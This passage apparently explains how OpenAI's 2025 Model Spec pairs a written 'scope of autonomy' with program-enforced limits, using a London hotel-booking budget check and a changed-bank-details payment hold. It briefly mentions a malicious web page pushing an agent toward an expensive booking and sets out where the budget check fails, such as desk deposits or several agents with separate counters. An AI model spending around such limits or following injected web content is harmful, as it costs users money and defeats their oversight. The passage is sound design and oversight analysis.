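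A low score can also result from an unclear rule. OpenAI says it begins some revisions when staff find that reasonable interpretations of a rule lead to different behaviour. Its standard for a good rule is that one reader can write an answer that another reader recognizes as clearly allowed or clearly forbidden. Researchers could measure this by having several people and several models judge the same answers separately. If the people disagree, the rule needs rewriting. If they agree with one another but not with the models, the models need more training. Agreement among the models alone would be weak evidence that the rule is clear, since they may share a bias such as the one about "must".

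### Formal limits inside a written specification

The two methods can work together. The 2025 Spec proposes that a model agree on a "scope of autonomy" with the user before starting a long task. The record of this agreement lists the tools the model may use, a deadline and a maximum cost, and has a field for further details in ordinary language. A conventional program can enforce the first three, while the language model interprets the last.

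In the Spec's example, a user wants to travel from San Francisco to London from 15 to 18 March and stay near Canary Wharf. The model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours for the bookings. Let T be the amount already spent. Before each payment of x dollars, the program checks this condition:

T + x ≤ 4,000

If the condition fails, the program blocks the payment. The total spent, T, starts at 0, and the program allows only payments that keep it within the limit, so it can never exceed $4,000. This holds even if the model misinterprets the user's request or a malicious web page causes it to attempt an expensive booking. "Near Canary Wharf" stays in ordinary language because the best hotel may be ten minutes further away but next to a direct train.

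The guarantee depends on every payment going through the program at its full price. It doesn't cover a deposit that a hotel charges at the desk, or spending by a second agent with its own budget. If the model delegates the flights, the hotel and the taxis to three agents with separate counters, they could spend $12,000 between them. The 2025 Spec requires all such agents to work under the same scope, which for money means sharing one counter.

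The case for this design is that a few limits hold however the model interprets its instructions, and people can check the record afterwards to see whether they were kept. The formulas are also short enough for a user to understand. SLEEC rules, by contrast, translate the whole norm into logic, including words such as "distressed" that a robot can easily misjudge.

One objection is that the limits easiest to check are rarely the most important. A program can count dollars, but no comparable formula can detect manipulation or determine whether a chemistry question is part of a plan to make a weapon. A firm that can prove its agent stays within budget may give customers too much confidence in everything else the agent does. Another objection is that a number can replace the judgement it was meant to support, as when law students used the poverty line instead of a court's test of hardship.

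A strict limit will also block some actions that the user would have approved. Suppose the last suitable room would bring the total to $4,010. The program blocks the booking, and under the 2025 Spec the model should then ask the user for a larger budget. For a hotel booking, this takes a few minutes. But if the agent asks about every small change, the user may start approving requests without reading them, a risk the Spec mentions. The designer therefore has to set the limit high enough that the agent rarely has to ask and low enough that the user can afford a mistake.

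Some rules can be split in the same way. For the bill with changed bank details, a program can compare the account number with the previous one and hold the payment if they differ. The language model can then read the supplier's letter and explain the change to the user, who decides whether to pay. The comparison works even if the letter is a convincing forgery, because it does not depend on the letter. It does not help with a new supplier's first bill, because there is no earlier account number to compare.
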